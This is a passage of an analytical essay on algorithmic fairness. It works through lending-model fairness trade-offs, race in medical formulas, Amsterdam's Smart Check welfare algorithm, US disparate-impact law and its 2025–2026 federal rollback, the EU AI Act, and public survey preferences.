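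Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 75. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average if the risk of default is below 40%. If the hypothetical lender loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it lends only to applicants with a 10% risk. It approves 4% of group A, whose average credit score rises by 1.5 points, and 72% of group B, whose average rises by 27. If it also approved everyone in A with a 35% risk, A's average would rise by 5 points. Approving those with a 75% risk as well would lower A's average.

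Now a regulator requires statistical parity, so the lender chooses the most profitable approval rate that it can apply to both groups. The outcome depends on how large group A is.

| Applicants in A per 1,000 in B | Approval rate in both groups | Change in A's average score | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | −0.25 | +27 |
| 150 | 60% | +5 | +22.5 |
| 500 | 4% | +1.5 | +1.5 |

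If group A is very small, the lender keeps group B's approval rate and lends to people in A who will probably default. If A has 150 applicants, the group gains, as the regulator intended. If it has 500, lending to A would cost the lender so much that it levels down instead, refusing nearly everyone in B.

A requirement to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group would work better in the first row. The lender would approve 60% of A, and A's average would rise by 5 points. But if A had only 20 applicants, the lender would approve 73% of them under the same requirement, and the average would fall by 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues show that neither requirement is always better for the disadvantaged group.

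They also show that measurement errors can strengthen the case for both. If the lender has overestimated the risk in group A, it is refusing people who would gain from a loan. For example, if applicants in A who score 0.75 really have a 35% risk, approving 72% of the group would raise its average score by almost 6 points instead of lowering it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could choose the approval rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example that rate is 60%, whatever the size of the group. But the lender would need to know how loans affect borrowers, and a credit score is only a rough guide to that. The researchers' results on credit scores from 2003 were in line with the theory, but they had to assume how much scores would change after each loan. They also modeled only one round of lending and assumed that refusing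 a loan does no harm.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, consider what happens when the same people apply again. The hypothetical lender breaks even on an applicant with a one-in-seven risk of default. If the applicant repays and their risk falls to 10%, the next loan earns the lender 0.3 units on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next loan. Approving the first loan is therefore worth about 0.26 units in future profit (6/7 × 0.3), while an applicant the lender refuses stays at the break-even point, where a later loan earns nothing on average. Approving people slightly above the current risk threshold can therefore benefit both them and the lender.

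Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under such conditions, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could improve profit or fairness without reducing the other by giving fairness more weight. This holds if fairness means improving results for the worse-off group. If it means equality between groups, the lender may also refuse more people in the better-off group, and the losses from those refusals can cancel the gain. In simulations with credit scores of Black and white Americans, small weights on fairness were again a poor choice for both profit and fairness.

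The result depends on the assumption that repaying a loan makes a borrower less likely to default on the next one. A lender that cares about accuracy can also gain when a borrower's situation gets worse, because the borrower can become easier to predict. If someone has a 50% risk of default, any prediction about them is wrong half the time. If a default raises their risk to 80%, the lender can predict another default and be wrong only 20% of the time.

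### Race in medical formulas

Doctors usually use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. A standard formula introduced in 2009 raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients. A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay a Black patient's referral to a specialist or place on a transplant waiting list. This was a strong argument for removing the adjustment, as was the fact that race is a crude guide to any one person's body.

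*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) presents a formula that estimates kidney function without using race. In the study's tests, the old formula typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one typically underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, so the gap between the two groups' typical errors more than doubled.

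Whether the new error is better for Black patients depends on the decision. It may bring specialist care sooner, but it may also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that is safe only for people with healthy kidneys. Formulas that omitted race but added a second blood marker, cystatin C, were more accurate and had a smaller difference between groups.

Removing race from a model can do clearer harm when the model is used to identify patients at risk. Khor and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after treatment. A model without race or ethnicity missed 12% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3% among white patients, and adding race and ethnicity narrowed the gap. Doctors might monitor a patient less closely if the model fails to predict a recurrence. The finding does not show that race causes cancer to return, and better information about patients'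 circumstances and care might make including race unnecessary.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because an algorithm used to look for fraud in child care benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

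Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and designed tests that the city ran on its own data. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more applications with errors, and avoid bias. A flag alone did not lead to rejection, but investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong.

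The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The training data poorly represented the people the model would score. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

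The city chose to equalise the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports gives the original model's results for people with and without Dutch citizenship.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
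| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the false positive share, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people whose applications did not need investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The false positive share understates this difference because its denominator includes people who did need investigation. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants did, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. The city thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency more than the harm to vulnerable groups, and rejected it for that reason.

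The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted for less if the person was non-Western and for more if the person was Western. The city did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. The model therefore learned a weaker link between non-Western nationality and wrongdoing, even though nationality affected its predictions only through other features.

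On the test applications, the correction nearly eliminated the gap in false positive share. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents. When base rates differ, the impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap, but they don't rule out narrowing several with a more accurate model. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in saying that reducing one gap always increases another in such cases.

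The city had also consulted its Participation Council, 15 people who included welfare recipients and advocates. The city dropped some features in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council asked it to end the experiment. The council thought it "disproportionate" to score everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal treatment by nationality could still leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

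Amsterdam ran a live pilot in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's public description of the model, the *Researchworthiness* entry in its Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

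A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has explained the reversal, which may be partly due to chance. If the model had scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. The city could not compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced their screening.

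Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later explained that a model with "enormous bias" would have been hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm. The research platform openresearch.amsterdam instead reports that the pilot had positive results on the chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. Lighthouse Reports' figures and Groot Wassink's explanation make that account hard to accept, though political opposition probably mattered too.

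After cancelling Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The cancellation protected people from an unreliable model but didn't make the existing process fair. The pilot also doesn't show how much correcting for bias reduced the model's accuracy, because the city never ran the uncorrected model alongside the corrected one.

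### What separates the cases

Property assessors had plenty of room to improve their methods. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical models to value homes, and many others relied on printed tables or comparisons chosen by hand. Since Cook County adopted a more flexible model in 2019, it has cut taxes for owners in the bottom 70% of the price range by more than $1 billion. A bank that has already spent years comparing models has fewer easy improvements left, so it should expect a further fairness requirement to reduce accuracy more.

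The quality of the records determines whether anyone can tell if a model has improved. When a home sells, an assessor can compare the estimate with a price set by somebody else. Amsterdam had to rely on officials' judgement of what deserved investigation, and a biased judgement would distort both the model and the test of it. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The records in Rodolfa and colleagues' study also vary in quality, since police decisions affect jail bookings more than they affect whether a student returns to school.

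Scarcity can also prevent levelling down. A programme with 500 places fills all of them, so a place taken from one person goes to another. A lender has no fixed number of loans, so it can satisfy a fairness requirement by making fewer, as it does when group A is large. Amsterdam's model had no fixed number of investigations either, which allowed the total to rise.

The effect of a mistake matters as much as how often it happens. In Kansas, someone wrongly selected for outreach receives an offer they don't need, while in Amsterdam, someone wrongly flagged may get a visit from an investigator. Loans are harder to classify because approval helps borrowers who repay and hurts those who default. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could still overlook some groups more than others, but it would do much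 less harm to the people it wrongly selected.

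## Who should choose the measure, and what law and the public have chosen

Who should choose a fairness measure is a separate question from which measure is right, because someone can have the authority to choose and still choose badly. A parliament may set a foolish tax, but knowing better does not give an economist the right to change it. Who should choose matters even if there is a right answer, because lenders and courts have to act while people still disagree about it.

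### Who has a claim to decide

Developers inevitably make some of the choices, since a model can't be built without a target variable. They also know best what a model can do. But they answer to their customers. The patients who missed out on extra care because a company had chosen to predict cost could not find out why.

The organisation that uses a model knows more about what the decision is for. A hospital can say whether a care programme should help the sickest patients or those whose care costs the most, and if the hospital is public, voters can hold somebody responsible. A private lender has a weaker claim to choose the measure, because it loses money when a borrower defaults but doesn't bear the harm to an applicant it wrongly refuses. A lender that took both into account might lose business to one that didn't.

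A regulator can set rules for every lender at once and demand records that no applicant could get. However, it has only the powers a legislature gave it, and new leadership can reverse its policy without a new law.

An elected legislature has the best claim to settle a conflict of values for a whole society. Unlike a lender, it can also compare a lending rule with taxes or grants that might do more to reduce the same injustice. But legislatures often write laws in general terms and leave the hard choices to others, and the people a model treats worst may have few votes or none. Amsterdam's original welfare model wrongly flagged non-citizens more often than citizens, and non-citizens cannot vote in Dutch national elections.

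The people being scored live with the mistakes, which gives them a strong claim to be heard. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, call those whom automated decisions may affect the largest group with a stake in them, and argue that designers need to know their priorities. Their claim to the final say is weaker, because their interests can conflict. A rule that helps good borrowers in group A might harm good borrowers in group B. People who are never scored also have interests, such as the neighbours of a defendant awaiting trial. In practice, the people scored rarely decide anything. When Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to end its experiment, the city continued it for another 20 months.

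These claims can be combined. A legislature can decide which groups the law protects and who has to justify a disparity, while letting a hospital decide what its programme is for. American discrimination law divided these decisions roughly this way for half a century.

### Disparate impact and business necessity

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact covers rules that look neutral but burden one group more than another without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

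The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the employer because the requirements disproportionately excluded black workers and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts this history while attacking the doctrine in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). In 1989, the Court rejected a claim that rested only on the racial make-up of different jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery. It reasoned that if employers could lose on raw numbers alone, they would have to adopt quotas. Since then, workers have had to identify the particular practice that causes a gap.

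In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination. Suppose, for example, that an employer's model predicts who would do a job badly and has the same figures as the hypothetical lender's model. The employer accepts 60% of group A and 80% of group B.

1. A rejected applicant from group A shows that the model causes this gap.
2. The employer must then show that the model is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It has a good case, since 75% of the people it rejects in either group would have done the job badly.
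3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. This could be an equally accurate model that rejects fewer people in group A.

The law therefore does not require any of the standard measures. If selection rates differ between groups, which violates statistical parity, the employer may have to justify the model, and evidence that it predicts performance can be enough. The statute doesn't define business necessity, which leaves open how good that evidence must be. Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 set a demanding standard. Under them, a selection procedure with a disparate impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it is relevant to the job.

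### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. A president cannot repeal a statute, so agencies have changed their regulations and their reading of the law.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the federal rules on fair lending. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, took effect on July 21. The rule removes the "effects test", the lending regulation's name for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the bureau reasons that the wording of the Equal Credit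 Opportunity Act, unlike that of some other discrimination laws, does not provide for disparate impact. The consumer group NCLC quotes the removed passage, which dated from 1977 and relied on the act's legislative history. The two sides therefore disagree about how to determine what Congress chose.

In June, the Office of Legal Counsel called the 1978 employment guidelines unconstitutional and argued that disparate impact should serve only to expose likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be related to the job. The workers in *Griggs* might not win under this test.

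The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has some authority over lenders, followed on August 7. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the commission's two remaining members, both Republicans, voted to stop bringing disparate impact claims. They also dropped the compliance obligations in three earlier settlements with car dealers.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has not quite finished rescinding the 1978 guidelines. Its July agenda listed a final rule to do so, according to the law firm Constangy's *The Big Ten*. By October, the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That month the commission also voted to rescind separate 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to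 rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The employer in the example has the same applicants, scores and error rates as before, but the Justice Department now thinks the employer needs a much weaker justification. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the administration also wants to end a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of private employers to report the demographics of their workforce each year. Without these reports, the government would find it harder to notice any disparity, including one caused by deliberate discrimination.

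### The charge that the doctrine makes firms decide by race

The agencies' main moral argument is that disparate-impact doctrine causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. An employer that fears a lawsuit over a racial gap can protect itself by considering race when it hires. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was unlawful, because the city had no strong basis for thinking it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The office takes the case as proof that the doctrine pushes employers towards race-based decisions even when they face no real liability.

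The charge has most force against separate cutoffs. If the employer accepted people in group A with a 75% risk of doing badly and rejected people in group B with the same risk, it would plainly be deciding by race. The charge has less force if the employer switches to an equally good model with a smaller gap and applies one threshold to everyone. The employer considered race when it chose the model, but the model need not treat any applicant differently because of race. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects this distinction, holding that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That is hard to reconcile with the third step of the statute, which the office keeps, since that step calls for employers to adopt an equally effective practice because it has less disparate impact.

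The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* adds that almost any rule affects some group more than others. The legal scholar Gail Heriot once offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification from a real case that had no disparate impact on any group, and nobody had claimed it. This is a good reason not to treat a gap between groups as proof of wrongdoing, and the business necessity defence exists to prevent that. The FTC answers that the defence often gives little protection in practice, but it cites only a dissenting judge and two legal writers, which is weak evidence for a claim about how thousands of firms behave. If the defence is too weak, strengthening it would be a smaller change than abandoning the disparate-impact doctrine.

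The FTC's argument about authority is better. The FTC points out that deciding which groups a discrimination law protects is among the most important political choices Congress makes. The commission's founding statute bans "unfair" practices without mentioning discrimination or listing protected groups, so its earlier leaders assumed a great deal of authority when they read a discrimination law into it.

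The same argument is less secure for lending. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted disparate impact under the credit act. The current FTC replies that those courts had not applied the Supreme Court's 2015 test of statutory wording. For employment, an appeal to Congress favours supporters of disparate impact, because Congress endorsed the doctrine in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore has to argue that the Constitution limits what Congress can require. Judges may disagree, and the office's opinion does not bind them, as the law firm Reed Smith notes.

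### Lawsuits and state laws

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* (Law360) describes this as the second suit against the lending rule. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in financial products that use AI, and that the old rule banned only practices with "no legitimate business justification".

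The plaintiffs' best evidence is that, as of 2023, lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. Those usual reasons for refusal do not explain the gap, though other differences between applicants might. The plaintiffs also cite a gap of 30 percentage points in home ownership between Black and white Americans, wider than in 1960. This is weaker evidence because wealth and earlier housing policy also affect home ownership. An opponent could add that the home ownership gap persisted through almost fifty years of the effects test.

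Some states have chosen differently from the federal government. American Banker reports that California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have passed laws that expressly include disparate impact, so that protection remains if federal enforcement fades. The FTC has complained that legislatures, rather than agencies, should make this choice, and in California the legislature has made it. The FTC accepts that its statement does not override state law, so a national lender may have to justify a disparity in California that federal agencies would ignore in Texas. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion has also complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

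### The European comparison

European Union law has kept a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination. An apparently neutral rule is unlawful if it puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Intent is irrelevant. "Necessary" is much harder to meet than "rational, convenient, or helpful", because a court can ask whether the employer could have achieved the same aim with less harm.

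The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, health insurance and criminal justice as high-risk. Their providers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act does not specify which fairness measure a system should meet, so providers, users and eventually courts will have to choose.

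These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, Europeans turned down by an algorithm have to rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection law.

### What the public prefers

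If officials disagree, it is tempting to ask the public. Bosri and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025, recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research. They assigned each person to one of four settings, and some participants then chose among four versions of an automated system. In the hiring version, the options were a system that

- "strongly favors brunettes" but is otherwise correct,
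- moderately favours brunettes and is slightly incorrect,
- slightly favours brunettes and is moderately incorrect, or
- does not favour brunettes and is highly incorrect.

The researchers counted the first two options as putting accuracy before fairness.

| Setting | Put accuracy first | Accepted strong bias | Accepted moderate bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentencing | 80% | 45% | 35% |
| Health insurance | 78% | 45% | 33% |
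| Mortgages | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Hiring | 68% | 37% | 31% |

The differences between settings were small enough to be due to chance, but a clear majority overall chose accuracy. That majority is hard to interpret because the wording made bias easy to accept. Brunettes have no history of exclusion from jobs or mortgages. The researchers deliberately wrote "favors" to avoid prompting socially acceptable answers, and some participants explained that favouring one group is better than marginalising another. Others reasoned that the favoured group was small, although brown hair is common. The researchers had also removed the option of having no preference after a pilot.

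The options also let participants remove the bias only by accepting a system that was "highly" incorrect. Fairness required only a tiny loss of accuracy in the four real programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, and someone who prefers a biased system to a useless one might happily accept that loss.

Preferences changed when participants had to choose between limiting bias and protecting privacy. In hiring, 76% chose to limit bias even if this made it easier for an employee to discover whose sensitive data had trained the system. In the mortgage setting, 60% chose to protect privacy. The sensitive information in the hiring case was a criminal record, which some participants thought employers should know about anyway.

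Many participants would have preferred a person to make the assessment. Before they saw any trade-offs, 76% of those in the hiring setting found a human assessor acceptable, compared with 44% for an automated system. The figures for mortgages were 73% and 46%. Insurance was the only setting where the two were about equally acceptable.

Earlier research has not found a favourite measure either. Bosri and colleagues reviewed that research and found that people disagree about whether statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds is appropriate. People tend to put accuracy first in medical decisions, and one study found that they preferred predictive parity when sensitive traits were involved.

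### Why a majority is not enough

Even a clear and well-informed majority would not show that a measure is fair. Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants belong to group B, the rest belong to group A, and everyone votes for the rule that suits their own group. B's rule would win by nine to one whether it made the lender wrongly refuse 20% of good borrowers in A or 80%. The margin depends on the size of each group, not the strength of A's complaint, and discrimination law exists largely to protect people who would lose such votes.

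People may also misunderstand what they are choosing. Some participants in Bosri and colleagues' study thought automated systems rely only on relevant facts, and one was sure that such a system "is not racist". A hospital that read only those answers might never have checked whether its model predicted illness or cost.

Legislatures also decide by majority, but they have safeguards that a survey lacks. Their members have to argue in public, courts can strike down laws that violate constitutional rights, and voters can replace legislators. These safeguards help explain why people should normally obey a law they think is mistaken, but they don't make the law right.

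Decision-makers still have reason to address public opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments on its lending rule, most of which the bureau said were opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Commenters are not a representative sample, and their numbers can't establish what Congress meant in the 1970s. But some may know from experience what happens to borrowers when nobody has to justify a disparity, which is a reason to consider the content of the comments rather than how many there are.
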